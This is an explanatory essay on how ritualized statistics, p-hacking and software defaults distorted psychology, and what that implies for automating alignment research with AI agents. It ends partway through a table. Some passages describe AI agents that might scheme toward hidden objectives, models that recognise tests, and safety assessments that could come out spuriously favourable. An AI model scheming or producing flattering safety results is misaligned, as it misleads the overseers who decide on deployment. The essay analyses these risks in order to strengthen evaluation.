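# Ritualized method in automated alignment research, and the lessons of statistics software

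## What is ritualized method, and what would it mean to automate alignment research?

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend and checking whether they do. Some developers, including OpenAI, plan to hand much of this research to AI agents, which are programs that write code, run experiments and report the results with little supervision. One worry about this plan comes from the history of statistics. From the late 1960s, software packages took over calculations that scientists had done by hand, along with some of the small judgements involved. In the same decades, many scientists applied one statistical test to nearly every question, whether or not it suited the question, and some published effects that did not exist. If agents run safety experiments with similarly little regard for whether the method suits the question, a laboratory could get many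 favourable results about a dangerous model.

### How a significance test works

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a memory drill works. She assigns 100 students at random to two groups of 50, gives one group the drill, and then asks everyone to memorise a list of words. The drilled students recall 14 words on average and the others 12. Within each group the scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their scatter) of 5 words. Chance alone will produce some gap between the groups. The typical size of a chance gap, known as the standard error, is 5 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 1 word, so the gap she observed is twice the standard error.

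A significance test turns this ratio into a p-value: the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if there were no real effect and the model's assumptions held. The assumptions here are that the students' scores are independent of one another, roughly bell-shaped, and about equally scattered in both groups. For a ratio of 2 and 100 students, the p-value is about 0.048, so if the drill did nothing, about one such experiment in 21 would still show a gap at least this large relative to the scatter, in either direction. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, and the drill's result is just under that threshold.

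The chance that the drill is useless, given a p-value of 0.048, depends partly on how many drills work in the first place. People often overlook this and mistakenly read the p-value as a 4.8% chance that the drill is useless. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drills work, and that experiments detect a working drill half the time. The experiments will detect 50 of the working drills. Of the 900 useless drills, 5%, or 45, will also produce significant results by luck. Nearly half of the significant results (45 out of 95) are then false, even though the test was applied correctly.

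The p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. With 10,000 students, even a gap of a fifth of a word would have been statistically significant. Nor does the p-value show whether recalling a word list is a fair measure of memory. That depends on the design of the experiment, and no calculation on the scores can settle it. This last limit is probably the most important for alignment research.

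### Ritual, p-hacking and forking paths

In *Mindless statistics* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer described a routine he calls the null ritual. Every time, the researcher sets up a hypothesis of "no difference" without stating their own hypothesis or any other alternative. If the p-value falls below 5%, they reject "no difference" and treat their own idea as accepted. The routine was established in psychology's courses and journals by the mid-1950s. In its 1974 manual for authors, the American Psychological Association warned against reading anything into results that narrowly missed significance and said to treat the results section "like an income tax return", advice that Gigerenzer remarks did not invite judgment.

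The ritual borrows from the work of statisticians who recommended different methods. Ronald Fisher, who devised null hypothesis testing, came to think that researchers should report the exact p-value and use the test only when they know very little about a problem. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted researchers to test two rival hypotheses against each other, with error rates chosen beforehand according to the consequences of each kind of error. Gigerenzer gives the example of a manufacturer of metal plates for medical instruments. A missed fault may harm patients, while a false alarm only halts production for a while, so she plans her sample and thresholds around that difference. A safety test on an AI system is more like testing the metal plates than like the memory drill, because releasing a dangerous model and delaying a harmless one differ greatly in seriousness, and a fixed 5% threshold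 doesn't account for that difference.

The idea extends beyond significance tests. A method is ritualized when people follow a procedure because it is expected of them, without judging whether it suits the question. They need not be dishonest or even prefer a particular outcome. A psychologist who runs the usual test on her drill without considering whether it fits, gets a p-value of 0.30 and reports a failure is still using a ritualized method.

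P-hacking does involve a preference, because it means trying several analyses or stopping points and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. Our psychologist might measure recall after an hour, a day and a week, then look at long words only, then at women only. If the drill does nothing and she makes five independent comparisons, the chance that at least one crosses the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Doing this well takes ingenuity and a close knowledge of the data, so it is not a mechanical routine. The two habits still reinforce each other, since the ritual sets the threshold that the p-hacker tries to cross. Gigerenzer's fictional "Dr. Publish-Perish" is a mild case. After seeing his data, he reports whichever conventional threshold his p-value clears, and feels vaguely guilty about it.

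Forking paths are harder to notice. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken gave this name to the many defensible choices in one analysis, which can bias a result even when the researcher runs only one test. Suppose the psychologist looks at her scores, sees that two of the drilled students recalled nothing, finds out that both were ill, and leaves them out. She then runs a single test and reports it. If the two zeros had been in the other group, where they would have helped her case, she might never have asked about anyone's health. Her p-value is valid only if she would have made the same exclusions whatever the data looked like, and she would not have. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices (variables, exclusions, controls and model). Eight choices with two options each allow 256 specifications.

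These problems need different remedies. A researcher who commits to a detailed analysis plan before seeing the data can no longer p-hack within that plan and has removed most of the forking paths. But the plan does not protect against ritual, because a researcher can commit to an unsuitable test as easily as to a suitable one.

### One alignment experiment, step by step

Much alignment research is structured like the memory experiment. Suppose a team has a new training method that should make a chatbot more honest. Nobody can measure honesty across every conversation the chatbot will have, so the team needs a proxy, something measurable that stands in for honesty. It chooses whether the chatbot corrects users who confidently state something false. The team writes 500 prompts that each contain such a claim and gives them to two copies of the model, one with the new training and one without.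 A second AI model grades every answer, and the metric is the share of answers that correct the user. The models, data, prompts, metric and comparison are all in place before the experiment runs, and together they make up the setup.

The old version corrects the user in 310 of 500 cases (62%), and the new one in 405 (81%). A standard significance test gives a p-value below one in a billion, and the team concludes that its method makes chatbots more honest.

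At each of these points somebody had to use judgement, or else let a habit decide:

| Point in the experiment | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|
| Proxy | Is a chatbot that corrects other people's errors also honest about its own? |
| Models | Will a result on a small research model hold for the larger one that the public will use? |
| Prompts | Do they resemble real conversations, and could the model recognise them as a test? |
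| Metric and grader | Does a polite hint count as a correction? How often is the grader wrong? |
| Comparison | Did the new method help, or would any extra training have done the same? |
| Analysis | Which answers are unusable? Is the score enough, or should someone read the transcripts? |
| Conclusion | How far is it from "corrects these 500 claims" to "more honest", and from there to "safe to release"? |

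All 500 prompts in the experiment contain a false claim, so a chatbot that had simply learned to contradict every claim would score 100%. Testing it on 50 prompts with true claims would have shown in an afternoon whether this had happened, while no reanalysis of the existing 500 could. If the training did teach the chatbot to contradict everything, the team has a spurious safety result, which is a finding that a model or method is safe that comes from the setup or from selection and is not true of the model in use. The team could have arrived at it through ritual, by using these prompts because every earlier paper had. It could also have arrived at it through the equivalent of p-hacking, by trying six sets of prompts and reporting the most flattering result, which can be done without computing a p-value.

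The psychologist can eventually check her drill by seeing whether students remember more in their courses. Alignment researchers may have no such check for advanced AI. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that developers cannot safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and then watch what it does. Progress in making models more capable is easier to check because benchmarks can directly score most of the targets, so developers can repeatedly train, test and adjust a model. Alignment researchers have to work from proxies and then judge how informative those proxies are.

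### The plans to automate it

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed aiming first for a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI system good enough at alignment research to help with the rest of the problem. In 2023 OpenAI started a programme to pursue this idea through its Superalignment team, led by Leike and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, whose first goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after both had left, but work on the plan continued.

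The philosopher Joe Carlsmith carefully defended the idea in a 2025 essay. He uses "alignment MVP" to mean AI labour that safely performs all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts do. He compares two routes to a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Humans could do all the research themselves, or they could first build the MVP and then work with it. Building the MVP should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could succeed alone, they could also succeed by the second route, and probably faster. The second route might also work when the first would fail. Speed matters a great deal if AI is meanwhile accelerating the development of more capable AI, since safety work that depends on "slow, scarce humans" would fall behind.

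Carlsmith separates this milestone from what he calls hand-off, the point where humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or any good. An MVP could still depend on human checking, so he distinguishes three kinds of work by how easily humans can evaluate them. Tasks where a number has to go up are the easiest. Empirical alignment research, such as the honesty experiment above, is harder, though he thinks it looks like normal science. Conceptual research is the hardest, because the main way to evaluate an argument is for people to think about it. He suggests automating the empirical part first and using the large amount of labour this provides to test and improve methods of evaluating the rest. He thinks there is "a real shot" at this, but he considers failure a serious possibility even if the AIs have no hidden aims of their own.

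He is optimistic about the empirical part because he thinks humanity has a pretty good record of evaluating normal science. The history of statistics bears most directly on this part of the plan, because the psychology that Gigerenzer describes was also normal science, with peer review, textbooks and well-trained people. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that repeated testing corrects errors well in physics but less well in fields such as psychology, where researchers struggle to verify a hypothesis with much confidence. An experiment that uses corrections of false claims as a stand-in for honesty seems much closer to psychology than to physics.

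Carlsmith also notes that someone reviewing a colleague's result usually has some evidence about how the colleague works, and in particular that the colleague was trying to get the right answer and not merely one that would pass review. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so the reviewer has to rely more on checking the output itself.

Bowkis and colleagues, who are critics of the plan, give the most detailed picture of how automation might proceed. They describe a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N works with human researchers to study how to align its successor, Agent N+1. This work produces an overall safety assessment, a judgement based on all the evidence of how likely the new model is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden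 objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The plan assumes that the first agent is not scheming, and the hope is that each increase in capability is small enough for the current agent to handle.

In the early stage of this programme, agents run experiments, try to improve a model's score on alignment metrics, build test environments, and monitor other models' outputs for misbehaviour. Humans choose the targets and broad directions, and combine the evidence into a safety assessment. Later, agents invent new metrics and lines of research, propose what to pursue, and write more and more of the safety assessments, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to their readers. By then, humans resemble a funding body that reads the results of its grants and decides what to fund next. Bowkis and colleagues argue that assessments from such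 a programme could be badly wrong without anyone noticing, even if no agent intends harm.

In the honesty experiment, an early agent runs the 500 prompts and a later one decides that honesty means correcting users.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues borrow Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which sit at two ends of a spectrum. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. Hardly anyone could write down exact rules for whether a photograph contains a bus, but anyone can tell by looking. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement on them is also systematically flawed. Bowkis and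 colleagues place two central parts of alignment research in that category: deciding how much one can infer from a proxy about the property it stands for, and combining pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions.

Much of the crisp work has fuzzy work inside it, so it is hard to give agents the crisp work and leave all the fuzzy work to people. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent attacks a model to find its weak points. Besides running attacks and counting successes, the agent decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did, and how to present the findings. It may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which gives the model a clue that it is being tested.

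Most of these small decisions probably don't matter much. A human assistant makes dozens of them a day without serious harm to science. The concern is that one agent, or many copies of it, may make the same decision the same way in thousands of experiments, while nobody remembers that there was a decision to make. Defaults in statistics packages, the settings that apply when the user doesn't choose any, are repeated and forgotten in the same way.

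### How far automation has come

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it expects could also do alignment research. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

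OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, that agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Writing such code is about as crisp as research work gets, so a crisp task, meaning one where failure is easy to see, is not necessarily easy to do.

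OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so part of the rise may reflect better choices by humans. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those were presumably the less clearly defined tasks, so the report's success rates mainly describe the work that is easiest to check.

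According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), staff researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind the recent model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas for long.

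Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its own measure in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a human supervised. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Claude also helped produce the 26% figure. According to the article, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how each kind of task gets done, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation.

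METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that abilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

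METR's figure of 1.9 is also a good small example of forking paths, because METR disclosed the forks. Its 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the data, runs from 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other laboratories. The estimates from different analyses therefore span a wider range than the confidence interval. Depending on which estimate they saw, readers could conclude that almost nothing had changed at Anthropic or that progress there had nearly tripled in speed.

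## Did statistics software create the ritual or inherit it?

Statistics software mostly inherited the ritual. The habit of running one test on everything came from textbooks and journal editors. American psychologists took up significance testing between about 1940 and 1955, when they still used desk calculators. SPSS, the package on which many social scientists later learned statistics, appeared in 1968, and by then most articles in psychology's main journals already used a statistical test. The packages did change how people learned statistics. They also let people use complicated methods they could never have worked by hand, which may well have made some kinds of thoughtless analysis more common.

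### How the test took over psychology

Around 1925, a typical article in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology* described individual participants' results in detail. *Statistical Rituals* (Gigerenzer, 2018) describes researchers of that period who knew their raw data well and whose participants were often colleagues with doctorates. When two averages differed, these researchers judged whether the difference was real from its size, the likely error and earlier findings. They did have one mechanical rule, expressed in a saying of the time, "A critical ratio of three, or no Ph.D." The critical ratio is the difference divided by its standard error, and the psychologist with the memory drill, whose ratio was 2, would not have met that threshold.

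In the 1930s American psychologists wanted to show that their field was useful, and much of their funding came from educational administrators. Administrators wanted to know whether new teaching methods raised average performance, so psychologists began to compare groups of pupils and needed a way to tell a real difference from luck. Fisher had developed such a method for agriculture and genetics. Psychologists wrote textbooks that taught it to their own students without the agricultural examples and most of the mathematics. The most widely read was probably *Fundamental Statistics in Psychology and Education* (1942) by J. P. Guilford, who was a psychologist, not a statistician. Few articles reported a significance test before 1940, but by 1955 more than 80% of those in four leading psychology journals did.

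Educational psychologists and parapsychologists were among the first to adopt the test, while researchers on perception resisted it for years. German professors, who felt no pressure to prove their worth to schools, adopted it much later, when German psychology followed the American model after the Second World War. The mathematics was equally available in both countries, which suggests that institutions mattered more than technique. Science News' *How the strange idea of ‘statistical significance’ was born* adds another motive, envy of the physical sciences after the Manhattan Project. That envy may help to explain why the practice became common in the 1950s, but not how it began, because Guilford's book came out three years before the first atomic bomb.

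In *Surrogate Science* (2014), Gigerenzer and Marewski blame the ritual on textbook writers and journal editors, not on the leading scientists of the day, several of whom objected loudly. Editors liked statistical significance because it gave them a simple and apparently objective reason to accept or reject a paper. In 1962 Arthur Melton, the editor of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, admitted to "a strong reluctance" to publish results that missed the 1% level.

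Publishers wanted simplicity too. The author of a bestselling textbook told Gigerenzer that his publisher had made him remove a chapter on Bayesian statistics, in which a researcher starts with a probability for a hypothesis and revises it as data come in. The publisher also made him cut the only sentence that hinted at a disagreement between Fisher and his rivals, Neyman and Pearson, because it wanted the book to present a single method. The author then confessed that he was a Bayesian at heart. A programmer can build a single method into software far more easily than several competing ones, but the single method existed before the software did.

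### What the recipe left out

The null ritual has three steps. At each of them Fisher, and Neyman and Pearson, had asked researchers to decide something for themselves.

| Step of the null ritual | What Fisher, in his later work, left to judgement | What Neyman and Pearson left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a hypothesis of "no difference" or "zero correlation", and don't specify your own | Which hypothesis to try to knock down; it could be "smokers will cut down by five cigarettes a day" | Which hypotheses to compare, and how large an effect would be worth having |
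| Reject it at the 5% level, accept your own idea, and report the next round threshold (5%, 1% or 0.1%) | How much the exact p-value should count, given everything else known | Both error rates and the sample size, chosen beforehand from the cost of each mistake |
| Always do this | Whether so little is known that this test is the right tool | Whether the problem is really a choice between set hypotheses, with costs that one can weigh |

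Pearson wrote in 1962 that he and Neyman had deliberately left "a gap" in their mathematics for personal judgement. The textbooks left no room for that judgement and hid that there had been a dispute. The index of the 1965 edition of Guilford's book lists about 100 authors, but not Neyman or Pearson.

Gigerenzer calls the result a ritual because it shares four features with social rites: a sacred number or colour (5%, or the colours of brain scans), repetition of the same action (the significance test), fear of punishment for stopping (by editors or thesis advisers), and wishful thinking (about what a p-value means). Several surveys have measured this wishful thinking.

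Gigerenzer pooled surveys that asked, in some form, whether a result with a p-value of 0.01 would be significant in 99% of repeat experiments. It would not, because if an experiment has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, an exact repeat has the same 50% chance, whatever p-value the first attempt gave. Yet 20% of the psychologists who taught statistics or methodology believed the false statement, as did 39% of other academic psychologists and 66% of students. Response rates were low where the surveys reported them, at 10% in one and 7% in another. Gigerenzer suspects that people who knew statistics were more likely to reply, in which case the false belief is more common than these figures show.

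These mistakes are evidence that many researchers believe in the ritual and aren't merely going along with it to get published, since someone who games a system usually understands the number they are gaming. The belief also makes repeating an experiment look like a waste of time, because a significant result seems to guarantee that a repeat would give the same outcome. The belief is older than the software packages. Anne Anastasi's 1958 textbook *Differential Psychology* explained significance as the extent to which a repeat investigation would give similar results.

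When Geoffrey Loftus became editor of *Memory & Cognition* in 1993, he asked authors to send figures and confidence intervals instead of routine p-values. Many refused, and he complained to Gigerenzer that the thought of giving up p-values made them deeply anxious. This is one editor's account, but it suggests that journals could not end the ritual simply by no longer demanding it.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack disputes Gigerenzer's account of the ritual's origins. In *The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson* (2025), a blog post that he says grew out of a long discussion with ChatGPT, he argues that psychology's practice is "pure Fisher" rather than a hybrid of two theories. Textbooks mentioned the risk of missing a real effect, a concept from Neyman and Pearson's theory, but researchers seldom calculated it. They almost never stated a specific alternative that the data could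 refute. Schimmack thinks the fixed thresholds came from the printed tables that everyone used before computers, not from Neyman and Pearson's control of error rates.

The two accounts are closer than Schimmack's title suggests. Both say that the ritual leaves out the specific alternative and the balancing of errors. They disagree about where the yes-or-no verdict at 5% came from. Schimmack has a good point here, because in 1935 Fisher called 5% "usual and convenient" and described experimenters as ready to ignore any result that fell short of it. But by 1956 he was writing that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance". So "pure Fisher" fits his 1935 position much better than his 1956 one, and neither position included telling people to use the test every time. Both accounts put the practice well before the computer, so their disagreement hardly matters to the question of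 software.

### Counting significant results before and after the packages

In 1959 Theodore Sterling published a survey of 362 articles from four leading psychology journals. About 97% of those that used significance tests rejected the hypothesis of no effect. None of the 362 was a replication of an earlier study.

That 97% is implausibly high. According to Gigerenzer, psychology experiments have typically had a 50% chance or less of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even if every psychologist in the 1950s had been right about every hypothesis, about half of their experiments should have failed to reach significance. An article with several tests has several chances of success, which narrows the gap, but it is hard to get from there to 97% unless psychologists were already leaving failures unpublished or unmentioned before anyone could buy a statistics package.

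Sterling, Rosenbaum and Weinkam repeated the exercise 36 years later, when statistics packages were widespread. *Publication Bias Against Null Results* (Hubbard and Armstrong, 1997) gives their new figure for psychology as 95.6%. Sterling and his colleagues concluded that the practices behind publication bias had not changed in 30 years.

The use of tests follows a similar course. *Negativland* reports figures from Hubbard and Ryan for the journals of the American Psychological Association. The share of articles using statistical tests rose from 17% in the 1920s to almost 90% by the 1960s, then more slowly to 91.7% in the 1970s, 92.6% in the 1980s and 93.9% between 1990 and 1998. Nearly all of the growth came before SPSS could have had much influence.

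These figures rule out software as the origin of the habit in psychology. They are much weaker evidence that software did no harm there, because both measures were already close to their maximum. If packages led psychologists to run five times as many tests per article, or to think half as long about each, neither figure would have changed. An effect of software is more likely to show up in the number of tests. Gigerenzer and Marewski cite a count of the *Academy of Management Journal* for 2012, which estimated an average of 99 p-values per article and a maximum of 578. Computing 578 p-values for one article would probably have been impractical on a desk calculator. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* reports a median of 13 per study in psychology over that period. Whether the extra tests led to more p-hacking is a separate question, which depends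 on evidence about p-values just under 0.05.

The question is also less settled outside psychology. Hubbard and Armstrong report that 61 of 76 sociology articles (80%) that used tests in 1969–70 had rejected the null hypothesis, which again is too early to attribute to SPSS. But the ritual reached other fields later, and in some of them its spread overlapped with that of cheap computing. The share of articles in the *American Economic Review* that did not distinguish statistical significance from economic importance rose from 70% in the 1980s to 82% in the 1990s. Software may have contributed to this rise, but it could equally reflect a younger generation of economists who had learned from the same sort of textbook.

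Decades of criticism have not changed the practice much either. In *Trends in null hypothesis significance testing*, Emmert-Streib (2024) studied publication records after the American Statistical Association and others had called for reform, and he described significance testing in the subtitle as "still going strong".

People created the ritual through what they taught and what they agreed to publish, and statistics packages then helped keep it going. Better-designed tools may therefore not be enough to keep rituals out of automated alignment research. An AI agent that learns from published papers, and whose work people or other models judge by the conventions of those papers, could pick up a field's rituals however well its developers built it. Alignment research is a young field with few fixed conventions, so its habits are probably still easier to change than psychology's were by 1968.

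### From punched cards to menus

Before SPSS, a social scientist who wanted a computer to analyse a survey usually had to write the program in Fortran. Norman Nie, Tex Hull and Dale Bent developed SPSS (Statistical Package for the Social Sciences) at Stanford University in 1968 so that staff and students could quickly analyse the large amounts of data they were collecting. It offered the basics: descriptive statistics, cross-tabulations and regression. Other universities soon wanted "the Stanford Package". After McGraw-Hill published the manual in 1970, the royalties grew large enough to threaten the non-profit status of the University of Chicago, where Nie and Hull then worked, and in 1975 they turned SPSS into a company.

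*SPSS as an ‘inscription device’*, by Uprichard, Burrows and Byrne, describes what happened next in British sociology. Sara Arber, who began teaching at the University of Surrey in 1974, recalled that her students punched their data and instructions onto cards and submitted them over a link to a computer in London. The next day they got a printout with either results or an error message. A single mistake meant punching the whole card again. Byrne remembers several failed runs before he realised he had typed exclamation marks instead of the number one.

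A researcher who gets one run a day has a good reason to decide in advance what to ask for, and Uprichard and colleagues note that the work demanded a fair understanding of statistics. But it also demanded typing, which many British academics couldn't do, and a great deal of care over column widths. Most of the labour that later disappeared was clerical, and doing it didn't make anyone a better judge of evidence.

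In Uprichard and colleagues' account, the larger change came with the personal computer. SPSS released a PC version in the mid-1980s. Users still had to write commands, but they could now do it at their own desks. Between about 1984 and 1992, SPSS strengthened its position as the industry standard. After 1992 the program moved to Microsoft Windows, where users could pick an analysis from a menu.

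Teaching also moved from the classroom to the computer lab. Earlier courses had spent more time on what data are and how researchers construct and interpret them. In the lab, as Uprichard and colleagues tell it, students learned to use the menus and find the important numbers in the results. Publishers brought out many guides to doing statistics with SPSS, and textbooks gave less space to the reasoning that turns a number into a claim about society. But Uprichard and colleagues also describe textbooks that concentrated on understanding data and gave almost no software instructions, and others that tried to teach both.

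Their evidence is fairly thin for so large a claim. It covers one discipline in one country and consists of their own experience, colleagues' recollections, a reading of textbooks and the company's account of its own history. They didn't measure whether research got worse. A sociologist who learned to click through menus in 1995 may have produced better work than one who avoided numbers in 1965. Still, the account is plausible, and counts of significant results could not have detected the change it describes, because people can run the same tests as before while fewer of them know why.

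### How a default freezes a judgement

Someone has to pick each of a program's defaults, often for a sensible reason. Thousands of people then use the setting without knowing the reason, or without noticing that there was a choice.

Defaults are older than computers. Gigerenzer and Marewski suggest that Fisher settled on the 5% and 1% levels because Karl Pearson, Egon's father and Fisher's great enemy, refused to let him have tables for any others. If so, the 5% threshold is partly the result of a personal feud. Researchers still use round thresholds, even though programs can now calculate exact p-values instantly and the practical reason for them is gone.

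A program's layout can also steer people without forcing anything on them. Uprichard and colleagues give the example of the stem-and-leaf plot, which shows the shape of a set of scores and prints the scores themselves. If two students in the memory experiment had recalled no words, the plot would show two zeros. A histogram, which shows only bars, might put those students in the same bar as others who had remembered three or four words. SPSS offered both charts, but the histogram was in the main graph menu, while the stem-and-leaf plot was a tick box under the options for another procedure, so users had to know it existed before they could look for it.

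Factor analysis is a more serious case because its defaults can determine what a researcher claims to have discovered. Suppose 100 people answer 20 questions about their mood, and a psychologist suspects that a few underlying traits explain the answers. The program calculates how strongly each pair of questions is correlated. In the usual procedure, it then finds the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation between people, then a second that captures the most of what is left, and so on up to 20. Each combination has an eigenvalue, the amount of variation it captures, on a scale where each question contributes 1. The 20 eigenvalues therefore add up to 20, and a combination with an eigenvalue of 6 captures 30% of the variation.

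The psychologist now has to decide how many of these combinations, or factors, to keep. She could consider what existing theories predict, look for the point where the eigenvalues level off, or check which factors reappear in a new sample. Packages such as SPSS offered a ready-made rule of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. The reasoning is that a factor summarizes the questions poorly if it captures less variation than a single question does.

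Keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 produces factors even when the 20 questions have nothing to do with one another. In the whole population every eigenvalue would be exactly 1, but in a sample of 100 people some questions will be correlated by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues up and others down. About nine of the 20 will end up above 1, the largest around 2, so the program will present about nine factors when there are no underlying traits. A larger sample doesn't help much, because with 10,000 people all the eigenvalues would be close to 1 but roughly half would still be above it.

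A second default concerns rotation. Once the psychologist has chosen how many factors to keep, she can rotate them, much as a mapmaker can turn the grid on a map, changing the towns' coordinates but not their locations. Every rotation fits the data equally well, so the data can't determine which is right. The standard method, varimax, favors factors that are each strongly tied to some questions and barely tied to the rest, which makes them easier to name. It also requires the factors to be uncorrelated. If her questions really measure anxiety and low mood, which often occur together, varimax will still represent them as two uncorrelated dimensions. Other rotations allow factors to be correlated, but she has to select one herself.

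The psychologist Henry Kaiser had proposed both rules by 1960, and had arguments for them. With the package, users no longer had to consider those arguments. Somebody doing a factor analysis by hand had to decide after each factor whether the next was worth several more days of arithmetic. Fatigue is a poor statistical criterion, but the labor did make people ask whether they needed another factor. A researcher using the package could publish a theory that mood has nine independent dimensions without having decided how many there should be or whether they should be independent. The arithmetic doesn't show how often researchers simply accepted these settings.

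The same could happen to the honesty experiment. Suppose its 500 prompts become a standard test that any agent can run with one command. The person who wrote the prompts may have known that a chatbot could score well by contradicting every claim, and may have meant to add some true claims later. But later agents that ran the command would see only an honesty score, with no warning about this flaw.

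### Warnings at the time, and what users gained

In the 1970s, critics in psychiatry complained that statistics packages let experimenters run multivariate analyses, which handle many variables at once, without going through a statistician who might refuse to run them. They thought misusing a method like factor analysis was more likely to produce a badly misleading result than misusing a simple test. This seems to me the best reason to think that software made matters worse, even though it did not start the ritual.

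The same critics blamed journal editors, who expected multivariate analyses and rows of p-values as a mark of respectability. The critics advised researchers to look at simple graphs of the data first and to repeat the study afterwards. Defenders replied that many psychiatric questions have no single outcome to measure, so researchers need multivariate methods and should interpret the results carefully.

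By the end of the 1980s, statisticians were warning about users of statistics packages who knew too little to understand the output. They also warned about statistics courses that taught the package instead of the statistics, and about courses in other subjects that taught students to run a package without explaining its methods. Most of these warnings were about teaching, and they match what Uprichard and colleagues later described in British sociology.

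The packages also did a lot of good. Correlating 100 people's answers to 20 questions means calculating 190 correlations, each of which involves 100 multiplications. That makes 19,000 multiplications before the factor analysis itself begins, and a tired person with a desk calculator will get some of them wrong. Researchers who wrote their own Fortran programs could make mistakes that nobody else would ever find. Thousands of people used the same package, so someone was more likely to find a fault in it, although until then it could affect all of their results.

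Access to survey data also widened. In the early 1970s, few besides governments could afford to run large surveys. Arber and two colleagues at Surrey, Nigel Gilbert and Angela Dale, later converted the government's General Household Survey into documented SPSS files so sociologists elsewhere could analyse it. The critics in psychiatry worried about researchers who bypassed their statistician, but an undergraduate at Surrey in 1975, who waited overnight for a printout from London, probably had no statistician to consult.

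## Did cheap computation lead to more p-hacking?

Cheap computation probably led to more p-hacking, but nobody has measured how much more. Every extra analysis gives a useless intervention another chance to look useful, and statistics packages made an extra analysis take almost no effort. The evidence that this made published results worse is much weaker. Much of it comes from experimental psychology, where an extra analysis never took much work.

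### How extra tries produce false results

If the memory drill does nothing, five independent tests have a 23% chance of giving at least one significant result. For k tests the chance is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for ten tests and 64% for twenty.

Scientists could calculate the effect of selective testing before they had statistics packages. In an essay first published in 1957, the sociologist Hanan Selvin imagined someone who looks over 20 differences, tests one that seems large, and finds it significant at the 5% level. The actual level, Selvin wrote, is 64%. The philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes the passage in *capitalizing on chance* (2013), a post on her blog Error Statistics, and suggests calling a p-value "unaudited" until someone has checked how the researcher arrived at it.

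The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but analyses of the same dataset rarely are. For example, students who remember many words after an hour will also tend to remember many after a day. If the two scores always moved together exactly, the second test would repeat the first and the risk would stay at 5%. In most real cases, the risk is between 5% and the figure the formula gives.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments in which any difference between the groups was due to chance. Each group started with 20 simulated participants. The simulated researcher had some freedom in collecting or analysing the data, and succeeded if any of the permitted analyses gave a p-value below 0.05. Simmons and his colleagues ran each scenario 15,000 times.

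| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes, and their average | 9.5% |
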